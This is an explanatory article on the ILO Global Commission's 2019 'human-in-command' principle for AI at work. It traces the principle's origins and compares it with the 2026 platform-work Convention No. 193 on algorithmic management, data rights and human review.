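# The ILO Global Commission on the Future of Work and its "human-in-command" approach to AI

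## What was the Global Commission, and what did it say about automation and AI at work?

The Global Commission on the Future of Work was a panel of politicians, executives, trade unionists and academics that the International Labour Organization (ILO) brought together in 2017. It examined how employment was changing and what governments, employers and unions should do about it. Its report, *Work for a brighter future*, was published on 22 January 2019 and deals mostly with training, social protection, wages and working hours. One short passage calls for a "human-in-command" approach to artificial intelligence, under which people rather than algorithms take the final decisions that affect work.

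The ILO is the United Nations agency for labour. Founded in 1919 and based in Geneva, it has 187 member states. It mainly writes international labour standards, the most important of which are Conventions, treaties that bind only the states that ratify them. The ILO is also tripartite, which means governments, employers' organizations and workers' organizations run it jointly. No other UN agency works this way, according to *What is the ILO?* by the International Organisation of Employers (IOE), which represents business at the ILO. So unions and employers both take part in negotiating any ILO rule about AI at work.

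Guy Ryder, then the ILO's Director-General, convened the Commission as part of an initiative for the organization's hundredth birthday in 2019. UN News reported at the launch that national dialogues in over 110 countries had preceded it. The Commission started work in October 2017 and held the last of its four meetings in November 2018. Stefan Löfven, the Swedish prime minister and a former welder and union leader, co-chaired it throughout. Ameenah Gurib-Fakim, then President of Mauritius, was the other co-chair for the first two meetings. Cyril Ramaphosa, who had worked in both trade unions and business and became President of South Africa in February 2018, replaced her for the last two.

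The Commission is usually said to have had 27 members, but only 23 signed the report. They included the head of the staffing company Adecco, the founding general secretary of the UNI Global Union, the president of the Ford Foundation and the leader of India's Self Employed Women's Association. Judging by the biographies in the annex, none of them was a computer scientist. The other four took part ex officio: Ryder and three current or recent officers of the ILO's Governing Body, including the employers' spokesperson, Mthunzi Mdwaba. They joined the debates but did not sign, which was meant to protect the Commission's independence. It also meant that organized business, as represented at the ILO, had not signed the report.

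The Commission's members had no power to bind anyone. They describe the Commission as independent and themselves as solely responsible for its recommendations. They addressed their report to the ILO's centenary conference in June 2019, where member states and representatives of employers and workers could decide whether to act on it. Ramaphosa and Löfven write in the preface that members may differ on some points and may not agree with every proposal.

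The commission made ten recommendations under three headings, which it calls pillars: investing in people's capabilities, in the institutions of work, and in decent and sustainable work. The eighth, on technology, is in the second pillar, alongside a guarantee of basic rights for all workers, more control over working hours, and stronger collective representation. The commissioners thus treated AI as an issue like hours and wages, which laws and collective agreements already govern, rather than as a matter of innovation policy or research.

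### The automation estimates

The commissioners made no forecast of their own. In an endnote they explain that they had gone through the existing predictions about technology and employment, found that these diverged, and decided against doing more modelling. What they printed instead, near the front of the report, was a table of other people's numbers:

- Frey and Osborne (2015): 47% of workers in the United States are at risk of losing their jobs to automation.
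- Chang and Phu (2016): 56% of jobs in five countries of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, are at risk over the next 20 years.
- The World Bank (2016): automation could reach about two in three jobs in developing countries.
- The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries (2016): on average 9% of members' jobs are at high risk. In another 50 to 70%, machines will take over many of the tasks but not the whole job.
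- The McKinsey Global Institute (2017): existing technology could fully automate less than 5% of occupations, but in about 60% of them it could take over at least 30% of the activities.
- The World Economic Forum (2018): nearly half of companies expect automation to shrink their full-time workforce somewhat by 2022.

The estimates seem to range from hardly anything to two jobs in three, mostly because each group counted different things. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, so if machines look able to do a bookkeeper's work, every bookkeeper in the country counts as at risk. The ASEAN and World Bank figures come from similar methods. The OECD figure is based on the tasks individual workers do, which differ considerably among people with the same job title, so a bookkeeper who spends half the week talking to clients drops out of the high-risk group. McKinsey also started from activities,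 but it reported a share of occupations, not of workers, and its lower figure covers only complete automation.

The method of counting can by itself change the headline figure considerably. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 40 of them bookkeepers. Software can handle most of the tasks in a bookkeeper's job description, but only eight of the 40 do nothing but the routine part. With the same software, the share of workers at risk is 40% when counted by occupation and 8% when counted by what each worker does. The number of occupations that machines could take over entirely is zero.

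"At risk" also meant that automation was technically possible, not that it was expected. A machine that can do a job may still cost more than the person doing it, particularly where wages are low. Only the World Economic Forum's figure is based on what anyone planned to do.

All six estimates predate ChatGPT, so they are best read as what well-informed people believed in the second half of the 2010s. ILO researchers have since built a measure for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) scored occupations task by task for "exposure", which is roughly how much of the work the technology could do. One in four workers worldwide, and 34% in high-income countries, are in an occupation with some exposure, according to the ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*. Only 3.3% of workers are at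 the highest level of exposure, and clerical jobs are the most affected. The ILO expects most exposed jobs to change rather than disappear.

The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) estimates that 22.9% of employment in Southeast Asia, nearly 80 million workers, has some exposure to generative AI, and again 3.3% has the highest level. The difference from the earlier 56% does not show that the danger has fallen by more than half, because the newer study covers eleven countries instead of five and a different technology, and exposure is not a probability of losing one's job. The exposure scores may also be too high for poorer countries. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that workers there do substantially fewer of the analytical tasks that generative AI affects, even in occupations that count as highly exposed.

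The ILO's text on the ASEAN study, which eTrade for all reposted, reports no evidence so far of large-scale job losses. But in August 2026 the ILO warned that AI was making it harder for young people to get a first job, as Swissinfo's *AI inhibits job prospects of young people, says Geneva-based ILO* (2026) reported. The 3.3% is also not an upper limit, because AI systems have become much more capable since Gmyrek and colleagues published their scores in May 2025. Their estimate may well become outdated as fast as the ones in the Commission's table.

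### Technology and the quality of work

Nearly everything the commissioners said about AI is on two pages of *Work for a brighter future*, under the heading "Technology for decent work". They begin by criticizing the debate about technology, which their own table illustrates, for focusing on how many jobs will appear or disappear and who needs retraining. They wanted equal attention for what technology does to the jobs that remain. Jobs that survive automation can still stop being "decent work", the ILO's term for work that is productive and fairly paid, offers security and equal treatment, and leaves people free to organize and to take part in decisions that affect them.

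The commissioners saw benefits in the technology. Machines can take over work that is dirty, dull or dangerous, and robots that work alongside people can reduce stress and injuries. Labour inspectorates could analyse data to find the sectors where violations are most likely, and companies and unions could use apps and sensors to check conditions along a supply chain. The commissioners also hoped that blockchain, a kind of shared and encrypted ledger, might guarantee the payment of minimum wages, an idea that now seems dated.

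But the commissioners also warned that automation can leave workers with less control over how they do their jobs and with less substantial, less varied tasks, so that their skills decline and their satisfaction drops. They cite no study for this, though some evidence has appeared since. FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, has gathered worker surveys from the Nordic countries. In the Norwegian survey, Hilde Nagell found that management by algorithm was associated with less autonomy, heavier workloads, lower trust and more stress. A survey like this cannot show whether the software caused the stress or whether already stressful workplaces are more likely to buy it. Nagell also found that the bad effects were not inevitable, and that workplace conditions seemed to matter a lot.

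The Commission held that the effects of technology depend on how work is designed, and the first part of its remedy was for workers and managers to make those design choices together in detailed "job crafting" discussions. The commissioners took the term from the organizational researchers Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton, who used it in 2001 to describe how employees reshape their own tasks and working relationships, often without asking anyone. The Commission used it for something closer to a negotiation. It is unclear how often such discussions happen. In the Finnish survey that FEPS collected, fewer than half of the respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them about algorithms or felt they could influence decisions about their use.

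The second part of the remedy is regulation. Right after the human-in-command sentence, the commissioners call for rules on "algorithmic management, surveillance and control" through sensors, wearables and other monitoring, to protect workers' dignity. They restate the old ILO principle that labour is not a commodity and add that it is not a robot either. Ramaphosa repeated the line in the launch speech, published by South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO, 2019). This call for regulation is in some tension with the gains listed above, because the same sensor can help an inspector check for excessive hours or a supervisor check for slow work. The commissioners do not specify where acceptable monitoring ends, but part of their answer lies in separate proposals on workers' data and digital labour platforms.

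### Algorithmic management and how common it is

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, with or without a human manager. In a call centre, for example, one program draws up the shifts, another routes customers to agents, and a third analyses calls to score each agent's tone. The scores feed a leaderboard, and the agents at the bottom get a warning, which a supervisor may or may not read before it goes out. Ride-hailing and delivery apps go furthest, since many of their drivers and couriers never deal with a human boss.

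When the Commission wrote, nobody had comparable figures across countries for how many ordinary employers did such things. Anna Milanez and two colleagues supplied the first in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). They surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States, and asked about 15 specific uses of software, from allocating schedules to tracking location to sanctioning poor performance. The shares of managers whose firms had such tools, which the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes, were these:

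| | Any tool | To instruct workers | To monitor them | To evaluate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Four European countries | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

American firms also pile the tools up. More than three-quarters of the US managers reported ten or more of the 15.

The totals in the first column look higher than they should because the survey counted software that merely collects data about workers. An electronic time clock probably qualifies, and many of the tools involve no AI. The OECD itself attributes the high totals to this broad definition. The narrower figures are more informative. Across all six countries, 23% of managers said their firms used software to reward good performance and 14% to sanction poor performance. These uses are far from universal, but they are no longer confined to gig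 work. The survey relied on managers' accounts of their own firms and did not ask the workers affected.

Sixty per cent of the managers thought the tools had improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information and letting them decide faster. Yet nearly two-thirds of those who used the software had at least one worry about it. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable when a decision turned out wrong, and 27% reported trouble following the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. Under a human-in-command rule, these managers would make many of the final decisions.

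## What does "human-in-command" mean, and where did the phrase come from?

The commissioners treated human-in-command as an existing idea. In *Work for a brighter future* they "subscribe" to it and describe it as an approach which ensures that "the final decisions affecting work are taken by human beings, not algorithms", but they don't define it further. The report has 88 endnotes but none for this description, and its bibliography omits the two earlier texts that best explain the phrase, a European advisory opinion from 2017 and an ILO working paper from 2018.

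The approach applies to artificial intelligence in the main text but to "technology" in the list of ten recommendations. The difference matters for simple software. A program that sends a warning after three late arrivals follows a fixed rule, so it is an algorithm but needs no AI. The Commission's sentence seems to exclude such a program in its first half but cover it in its second.

### The European opinion of 2017

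The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is an advisory body in which employers, unions and other civil society groups comment on EU policy. On 31 May 2017 it adopted *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion drawn up on its own initiative. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer from the workers' group, was the rapporteur, the member responsible for the text. *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish version in the EU's Official Journal, gives the vote as 159 to 3, with 14 abstentions, so human-in-command had support beyond the unions.

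The EESC's members wanted AI development to be responsible, safe and useful, with machines remaining machines and people keeping control over them at all times. The phrase "machines remain machines" probably had a legal purpose, because some European politicians were then considering a legal personality for robots. The EESC opposed this in the same opinion. It feared that developers and users would take less care if the law could hold the machine responsible instead of them.

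For Muller, control included being able to refuse AI before anyone buys a system, as well as being able to switch it off. In the press release, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, she said that humans should be in command of "if, when and how" AI is used in daily life. That includes deciding which tasks to hand over to AI, and whether people want it to do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions at all.

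The opinion uses the phrase again in a passage on people and machines working together, where the human in command is the worker using the machine rather than society or the employer. The EESC wanted workers to help develop the systems they would use, so that they kept enough autonomy and control, and some pleasure in the job.

In these passages, the EESC did not require a person to take every final decision. Its members knew that algorithms were already assigning work without human involvement, and they worried about the effect on working conditions. But they left open which decisions AI could take and when a human should, or must, step in. Muller suggested an answer a year later, which Solal (2018) reported for the news service Agence Europe in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. Where the risk is high, a human should decide, perhaps with a machine's help. Otherwise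 the machine may decide, provided a human can explain its reasons, and this condition is what requires a human "in command". Solal was paraphrasing spoken remarks, so Muller may have made the distinction less sharply. Still, on this account a human can be in command of a decision that a machine has taken, which the Commission's definition rules out.

The EESC kept to its broad version in a position paper of January 2019, the month of the Commission's report. The paper repeated the formula about people retaining control over machines and again did not mention final decisions (EESC, 2019).

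### De Stefano and the employer's authority

The idea of human review at work appears much more clearly in a paper that the ILO itself published. *Negotiating the algorithm* (De Stefano, 2018) quotes both of the EESC's passages and applies them to managers' powers. Valerio De Stefano, a professor of labour law at KU Leuven in Belgium, starts from the employment contract, which exchanges work for pay but also gives the employer legal authority to direct, monitor and discipline the worker. Labour law exists in large part to limit that authority. Software lets managers watch more of what people do and act on more of it, so De Stefano thinks the limits have to grow too.

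Several demands follow from this. A human should review any AI decision to speed up the work, and any disciplinary measure based on automatically collected data, before the employer carries it out. Workers should know the criteria by which software rates them. If a self-learning system could revise those criteria by itself, a human should make the final decision to change them, tell the workers, and be prepared to negotiate. More generally, any managerial decision that AI suggests should be open to review by people who, together with their organization, remain legally accountable for it.

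The point about accountability is a response to a proposal to give robots legal personality, which appeared in a 2016 draft report of the European Parliament. Defenders of the proposal compared it to the legal personality of companies. De Stefano replied that companies already sometimes use that status to shed their obligations to workers, and that owners of robots could do the same. On this view, an employer should never escape liability by showing that a machine-based process produced the decision.

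De Stefano left much of the detail to collective bargaining, arguing that legislation can set a general framework but technology changes too quickly and differs too much between workplaces for a single set of rules. Unions and employers could agree on what data to collect, how to use it and even who owns it. He admits that this would be slow and that both managers and trade unionists would need a lot of training. Bargaining also requires a union strong enough to negotiate, which many workplaces do not have.

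The commissioners may have taken the phrase from De Stefano. ILO staff supplied them with research, and they share De Stefano's complaint that the automation debate focused too much on the number of jobs. They also emphasised "final decisions", as De Stefano did for changes to the criteria, whereas the EESC did not. But the phrase could have reached them by other routes. Philip Jennings, a member of the Commission, led UNI Global Union until 2018, and its *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) had already given unions a list of demands about AI at work. In the month the Commission reported, industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a brief subtitled "Humans must stay in command". Such wording was common among European trade unionists, and no published source shows which text the commissioners drew on.

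### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Eleven weeks after the Commission's report, human-in-command acquired a more technical meaning. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had appointed a group of experts on AI in 2018, and on 8 April 2019 they presented the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The experts listed three approaches to human oversight:

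- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The experts added that this is often neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while the system is being designed, and they monitor it once it is running.
- **Human-in-command:** people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it, or keep the power to override it.

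For example, a delivery app may use software to assign orders to couriers. With a human in the loop, a dispatcher confirms each order before it goes to a courier. With a human on the loop, the software assigns the orders while the dispatcher watches and steps in when something looks wrong. A human in command decides whether software should assign orders at all, what information it may use, and when the dispatcher takes over.

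The Commission therefore uses the name of the broadest of the three approaches, but its definition, that a human makes the final decision, is close to the narrowest, human-in-the-loop. A company can meet either standard and fail the other. For example, a clerk might approve every warning that a scoring system proposes at a firm where nobody has ever asked whether staff should be scored at all. The clerk makes the final decisions, but hardly anyone is in command in the experts' sense. Alternatively, a firm and its union might spend months agreeing on a formula for rest breaks, test it, and then let software apply it without approval. People are firmly in command in that case, but an algorithm makes the final decision about each break.

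The three definitions came out after the commission's report, so the commissioners were not misusing a settled term. The expert group, known as the AI HLEG, had not yet included the three categories in the oversight section of its December 2018 draft. There it called for more or earlier human intervention where a system had more impact on society, and for people at work to be free to depart from an AI system's recommendations. Usage is still not fully settled, and "human-in-command" sometimes refers to a person who takes an active part in every decision.

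The commissioners could also reply that the broader idea is in their report under other names. They asked workers and managers to discuss the design of jobs, and governments, employers and unions to steer the development of technology in a way that respects workers' dignity. This is a fair reply, but in practice people quote the human-in-command sentence by itself, and that sentence covers only who makes the final decision.

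### What the Commission left open

The sentence covers decisions "affecting work", which could include almost anything an employer decides, from dismissals to shifts, pay rates and single tasks. If a platform has 5,000 couriers who make 20 deliveries a day, its software assigns 100,000 orders daily. Spending ten seconds on each would take a dispatcher about 278 hours, so the platform would need about 35 full-time employees just to approve assignments, and few of them would do more than click. Read literally, the Commission's rule would either end automatic dispatch or make human approval a formality. The rule makes sense only with a threshold of seriousness, such as Muller's level of risk, and the Commission did not provide one.

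A threshold creates its own problem because small decisions add up. No single order matters much to a courier, but software that regularly gives someone the short, badly paid trips can cut that person's income as much as a lower pay rate would. To address this sort of harm, somebody has to look at the pattern or the rule behind it, rather than review individual decisions.

"Final" is no clearer. It may mean the last step before something happens, in which case a person must approve a dismissal before it takes effect. It may instead mean the decision that nobody can reverse, which would let software dismiss people immediately as long as a human heard the appeals. An employer might even argue that a director made the final decision in January by approving a rule for the software to follow all year. The commissioners probably meant the first, but their wording allows all three. De Stefano was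 more careful about discipline and the pace of work, requiring review before the employer acts, but asks only that other decisions suggested by AI be "subject to review", which could also happen afterwards.

The commissioners also did not specify which human should be in command. Their wording covers a manager who confirms a penalty, but also an outside contractor who handles hundreds of cases a day and has never met the worker. The EESC had also wanted the worker to be able to disagree with the machine. A courier who can ignore the app's suggested route has some control over the technology, but loses it if a supervisor confirms a penalty for ignoring the route, even though a human has made the final decision. The Commission's wording allows both situations.

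### A courier's closed account

An invented case shows how much the three readings differ. A food delivery platform gives each courier's account a fraud score from 0 to 100, and its software closes any account that scores above 90. One Friday evening a courier's phone loses its signal under a railway bridge, and its recorded location jumps two kilometres. The software treats the jump as a faked location, raises the score to 93 and closes the account. This closure, or deactivation, ends the courier's access to work on the app. No ILO treaty dealt specifically with platform work until Convention No. 193 in 2026, and the commissioners left local app-based jobs out of their proposal for platforms. But they put no such limit on the human-in-command sentence, so it should cover the courier.

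**Before the closure,** the EESC's approach requires the most of the platform, while the Commission's sentence requires nothing. Under the EESC's approach, people would first have to decide whether a fraud score should be able to close accounts at all. Couriers, some of whom would probably know about the bridge, would help develop the system. A later EESC opinion, *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), added that employers must inform and consult workers and their representatives before introducing AI that changes how workers are supervised or evaluated. De Stefano would have the platform negotiate the criteria with a union, including the limit of 90 and the weight of location data, and bargain again if the software's criteria changed.

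When the score reaches 93, the Commission's rule applies, at least if "final" means the last step. The software may flag the account, but a person must decide whether to close it. The commissioners did not specify how long that person should take, what information they need or whether they must hear from the courier. De Stefano would also require a review before the account is closed, since closing it on the basis of collected data is effectively a disciplinary measure, and would make the reviewer and the platform legally responsible for the result. Under Muller's test, the answer depends on the risk. Losing one's income looks like a high risk, so a human should decide. If the platform persuaded a regulator otherwise, the software could close the account as long as somebody could explain why. Any human reviewer would need real freedom to overrule the score, because the EESC held in 2019 that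 people must be able to decide differently from an AI system.

After the closure, the courier wants to know what happened and how to get back to work. The EESC wanted people to be able to explain an AI system's decisions, so the platform would have to trace the closure to the jump in location. It also asked for clear rules that make a person or a company responsible, as it doubted that oversight alone would settle who was to blame. Under De Stefano's approach, the platform could not use the score as a defence, though De Stefano does not describe an appeal procedure. The Commission's sentence does not provide for an explanation or an appeal. If a human decision on appeal is enough to count as "final", the platform could still comply if it closed the account on Friday and had someone look at it on Monday, after the courier had lost a weekend's pay.

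De Stefano's version would protect this courier best, but only if there is a union to negotiate with, and many platforms treat their couriers as self-employed. Without a union, the courier's protection depends mostly on the reviewer, who sees a score of 93 and may not think to check the map.

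## What did the Commission propose on workers' data and platforms, and what has become an ILO rule?

The commissioners dealt with workers' data in a single paragraph. New technologies generate a lot of it, which threatens workers' privacy and can do other harm depending on how employers use it. Job-matching software, for instance, may reproduce old prejudices. In their report for the ILO they made five proposals:

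- Governments should regulate the use of data and "algorithmic accountability" at work.
- Employers should tell workers about any monitoring, and have policies on transparency and data protection so that workers know what the company tracks.
- There should be limits on collecting data that might prompt discrimination, such as union membership.
- Workers should have access to their own data.
- Workers should have the right to hand that data to their representative or to a regulatory authority.

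"Algorithmic accountability" is the vaguest of these, since the commissioners did not say who should answer to whom, or for what. The right to hand over data is probably the most useful. One courier's records may show a month of short, badly paid trips, but that could be bad luck. If 200 couriers give their records to a union, it can check whether the app sends such trips to people who turn down night shifts.

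The limit on sensitive data is weaker than it looks, because an employer can guess some of this data without collecting it. The International Trade Union Confederation, or ITUC (2025), describes software that searches for signs of union organizing, such as certain keywords or an increase in messages between workers. An employer can use it to guess who belongs to a union, so a useful rule would have to cover guesses too.

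Little of this was new to the ILO. Its 1997 code of practice on workers' personal data already advised employers to explain monitoring in advance, to give workers access to their files, and not to collect data on union membership unless a law or collective agreement allowed it. The code also advised employers not to base decisions about a worker solely on automated processing of that worker's data, and not to judge performance solely on data from electronic monitoring.

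So the ILO had published a weak version of human-in-command, covering all kinds of workplaces, 22 years before the Commission's report. A supervisor who glances at a score before signing a warning can argue that the decision no longer rests "solely" on the software. The code is also only advice, which states don't ratify and employers don't have to follow.

### A maritime treaty as a model for platforms

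For digital labour platforms, the Commission recommended a stronger measure: an international governance system that would set minimum rights and require both platforms and their clients to respect them. It recognized that platforms gave many people new income, but sometimes for less than the minimum wage and with no official way to complain about unfair treatment. The work is also spread across many countries, which makes it hard for any one government to enforce its labour law.

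The Commission's inspiration was the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which it called in effect "a global labour code for seafarers". The comparison is good up to a point. A ship may have a Greek owner, a Liberian flag and a Filipino crew, much as a data-labelling job may involve an American platform, a German client and a Kenyan worker. But the maritime treaty works partly because ships, unlike online platforms, have to come into port. Inspectors there can board and detain a ship with bad conditions, even if its flag state never ratified the treaty.

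In June 2019 the ILO's members adopted the Centenary Declaration for the Future of Work, their political response to the centenary debate. It gave the proposals on data and platforms some basis in an agreed ILO text by calling for policies that protect privacy and personal data and respond to the digital transformation of work, including platform work. It does not mention AI or human-in-command. Its general theme is a "human-centred" approach, which also covers training, social protection and much else, and does not specify who makes decisions.

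### What the platform Convention requires

The ILO's Governing Body put platform work on the agenda for a new standard in March 2023. A study for that body had found that existing standards applied to platforms in principle but did not fully deal with algorithmic management. At the June 2025 conference, most governments and the workers' delegates decided that the new standard should be binding. Employer delegates and some governments, including those of Switzerland, India and the United States, opposed this, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO commits to international standards on gig work* (2025).

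The result was the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (No. 193, 2026), which requires states to impose duties on platforms. It covers online and local work, and self-employed people as well as employees, though a state may exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if it gives its reasons. A company counts as a platform only if it uses "automated decision-making systems". Any large delivery app does, but a smaller firm might argue that the treaty does not apply to it because its software only advises human dispatchers.

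Under Article 13, platforms must tell workers before they start that automated systems will monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work. They must also explain how far this affects working conditions or access to work, and give workers' representatives the same information. This goes beyond the Commission's proposal, which covered only monitoring. But platforms do not have to disclose how a system reaches its results or announce later changes to it. Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026) had asked for both, along with a public register of the systems in use.

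More disclosure alone might not help much. Spain already requires employers to give workers' representatives the parameters and rules behind their algorithms. But the law has been little used because neither unions nor labour inspectors are equipped to deal with such complex tools, according to an article in Bot Populi by a writer from Public Services International, a federation of public-sector unions.

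Article 14 requires "responsible use" of automated systems, consistent with the ILO's fundamental rights at work, which include safety, non-discrimination and the freedom to join a union. According to the same Bot Populi article, this requirement rules out bonuses that tempt couriers to speed, or lower pay offers for migrants and mothers because they are more likely to accept them. That reading is plausible, but the Convention does not define "responsible", and governments that want to do little can interpret the word more narrowly.

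Article 16 allows platforms to process workers' personal data only for the legitimate purpose for which they collected it, and not in ways that conflict with the Convention. Workers can ask to see their data and to have it corrected or erased, subject to laws on keeping records. The Commission did not propose correction or erasure, but it did propose a right to pass data to a union or regulator, which the Convention does not include. A courier who obtains their data could presumably still give it to a union, but a platform might object that it reveals business secrets, which Article 24 obliges governments to protect.

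### Article 15 and human review

Article 15 comes closest to the Commission's human-in-command sentence. It applies to decisions generated by an automated system. Workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. They can also request a review, "as appropriate", of decisions to withhold money, suspend or close an account, or end the working relationship. Platforms must provide both "without unreasonable delay" and with "appropriate human involvement".

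The article doesn't require human involvement in the original decision. It requires some at the review stage, but a person doesn't have to decide the outcome or have the power to overrule the software. A platform could let its software recheck the case and have an employee send the reply. Many readers have mistaken the article for a right to human review. The law firm DLA Piper's *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy* overstates it by reporting that the Convention "requires access to human review" when a platform closes an account. Le Poidevin also overstates it in a news story on the vote, writing that platforms must allow human involvement in key decisions.

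The article's qualifications weaken it further. Governments may take account of a worker's employment status, which could leave self-employed couriers with less protection. The article is also limited to decisions that a system "generated", which gives platforms an odd incentive to add a human sign-off. Having a clerk click "approve" before each closure would satisfy the Commission's sentence, at least on paper, but the platform could then argue that the clerk made the decision and that it owes the courier neither an explanation nor a review.

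The Convention would allow a stricter national law, such as one that defines "appropriate human involvement" as a decision by a trained person with the authority to reverse the result. But a government that required less than this could also claim to comply.

The Convention would somewhat help the courier whose account closed after a false jump in location. The platform would have to disclose beforehand that software monitors couriers and can close accounts, but it would not have to disclose that the limit is a score of 90. The software could still close the account on Friday evening. The courier could then ask for an explanation and a review, and a reply on Monday would probably not count as unreasonable delay. The new right to correct data may help most, since correcting the location record would remove the reason for the closure. But the platform would not have to reopen the account during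 the review.

### How the wording changed

The ILO's secretariat published drafts in August 2025 and March 2026, according to slides from the organization's training centre, ITCILO. The August 2025 draft used the phrase "human review". The secretariat then proposed to make this clearer by writing "review conducted by a human being", and the ITUC agreed. In the final text, the clause on reviews no longer mentions a human, and a separate paragraph refers to "appropriate human involvement".

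The ban on unfair deactivation, now in Article 17, changed in a similar way. Both drafts would have prohibited closing an account on discriminatory or otherwise "unjustified" grounds, but the adopted version replaces "unjustified" with "unlawful". Closing the courier's account because of a faulty signal is plainly unjustified, but it may be legal in many countries, especially if the courier is self-employed.

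Privacy International had found even the earlier wording too weak because it did not cover notice or procedure. With two other groups, it asked for notice before an account is closed, an automatic explanation, and a pause on the closure until a human had reviewed it. The final text includes none of these.

Before March 2026, the draft Convention also limited the monitoring of workers' communications and union participation, the processing of their health data, and the collection of data through their devices when they were not working. The secretariat moved these limits, along with provisions against automated systems that discriminate or damage workers' health, into an accompanying Recommendation, which gives guidance but is not binding. The conference then ran out of time and did not adopt the Recommendation. The new standard therefore has no specific protection for data on union membership,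 which the Commission had used as an example of data that employers should not collect freely.

The unions blame employers for some of this. The article in Bot Populi describes an employers' spokesperson who regularly opposed positive duties or tried to soften them, often by adding "according to national law and practice". It attributes the loss of the Recommendation to sustained delays in the talks. By its account, a 2025 proposal to give workers and their representatives access to source code angered American employers so much that they urged their government to stay in the ILO just to fight it.

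In *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, an article for the law firm Littler, the other side's lawyers, MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, agree that the provisions on automation were "very heavily contested". One reason was the argument that the ILO has a mandate to regulate labour but not technology.

None of these objections is to the human-in-command principle itself. A company can agree that people should make the final decisions about work and still oppose publishing its code or accepting new legal duties. The principle may have escaped criticism because the Commission's wording required little of anyone in particular.

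### The vote and ratification

The conference adopted the Convention on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports 36 abstentions, while MacDonald and colleagues report 38. Delegates vote individually, and each country sends two for its government, one for employers and one for workers. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against the Convention, and those of the United Kingdom, Argentina, Bangladesh, Chile and Libya abstained. Employer delegates did not all vote the same way, but according to the unions most of them supported the final text.

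The Convention enters into force twelve months after two states have registered their ratifications. It therefore binds no state yet and cannot take effect before June 2027. Unions have started to press for ratification. In Mauritius, a delegation met the labour minister about it on 7 September 2026, as BWI's *Mauritius* reports. MacDonald and colleagues expect dozens of countries to ratify, including many in Europe, but not the United States.

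Cross-border work, the reason for the maritime comparison, remains difficult to regulate. Each state must apply the Convention to platforms operating in its territory and to people working there. If Kenya ratified, a Kenyan data labeller would have rights under Kenyan law, but Kenya would have to enforce them against a company that may have no office there. The Convention has no equivalent of port inspections. It also gives the client in Germany no duties, although the Commission wanted clients to respect minimum rights as well.

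### AI in the rest of the economy

Convention No. 193 covers only platform work, so it does not protect a warehouse worker whose scanner sets the pace and whose score triggers a warning. Yet most of the managers in the OECD's survey who used such software ran ordinary firms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*, a legal blog post, proposes that lawmakers and courts use the Convention as a benchmark for these workplaces too. Workers need an explanation and a review when software shapes a decision about their livelihood and they can't see why, largely regardless of whether their employer is a platform. National courts sometimes draw on ILO standards that do not bind them. But the post accepts that ordinary workplaces may call for different rules, for example because employees there already have ways to appeal.

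Some governments have acted without waiting for the ILO. The Australian state of New South Wales has extended its health and safety law to cover risks to all workers from "digital work systems". Union safety representatives who suspect a breach can inspect the systems, with reasonable help from the employer.

Gilbert Houngbo, who succeeded Ryder as Director-General, presented an ILO report on AI, *A moment of choice* (2026), to the same conference that adopted the Convention. In it, Houngbo calls for "meaningful human oversight" of AI in recruitment, performance management and surveillance, but does not use the phrase "human-in-command". Houngbo also notes that existing standards do not explicitly address algorithmic management. So far the ILO has only asked governments, employers and unions, through this report, whether they need more guidance and how oversight could work in practice.

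Houngbo points out that many employers buy their software from outside vendors and may not understand its logic or biases. They remain legally responsible for decisions they cannot properly assess, while the vendor may escape scrutiny. Requiring a human to decide does not solve this if that person understands the software no better than the worker does. Houngbo applied the principle in a small way to his own report. He discloses in a note that ChatGPT helped to improve the language of some passages, and that he then reviewed and edited everything and takes full responsibility for it.

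The ILO has also begun to address AI by industry. In April 2026 a meeting in Geneva agreed on conclusions about AI in manufacturing. They cover skills, safety, rights at work and dialogue between employers and unions, according to Digital Watch's *ILO sets first global framework for AI use in manufacturing sector*. They are meant to guide national policy and do not have the legal force of a Convention. IndustriALL, a global federation of industrial unions, welcomed them as a step towards proper rules in countries that have few or none. The conclusions were due to go to the Governing Body for approval in November 2026. In 2027 the annual conference will hold a general discussion on technology, productivity and decent work, which could lead to a new standard later but will not itself produce one.

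The 2019 proposals compare with the Convention as follows:

| Proposal in 2019 | Convention No. 193 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate data use and algorithmic accountability | "Responsible use" (Art. 14); data only for legitimate purposes (Art. 16) | A definition of responsible use |
| Tell workers about monitoring | Information before work starts, also for representatives (Art. 13) | How the system works; notice of changes |
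| Limit data that could prompt discrimination | Only general rules on discrimination and data (Arts. 3, 16) | Any specific limit on union or health data |
| Give workers access to their data | Access, correction and erasure (Art. 16) | Exceptions depend on national law |
| Let workers pass data to a representative or regulator | None | The right itself |
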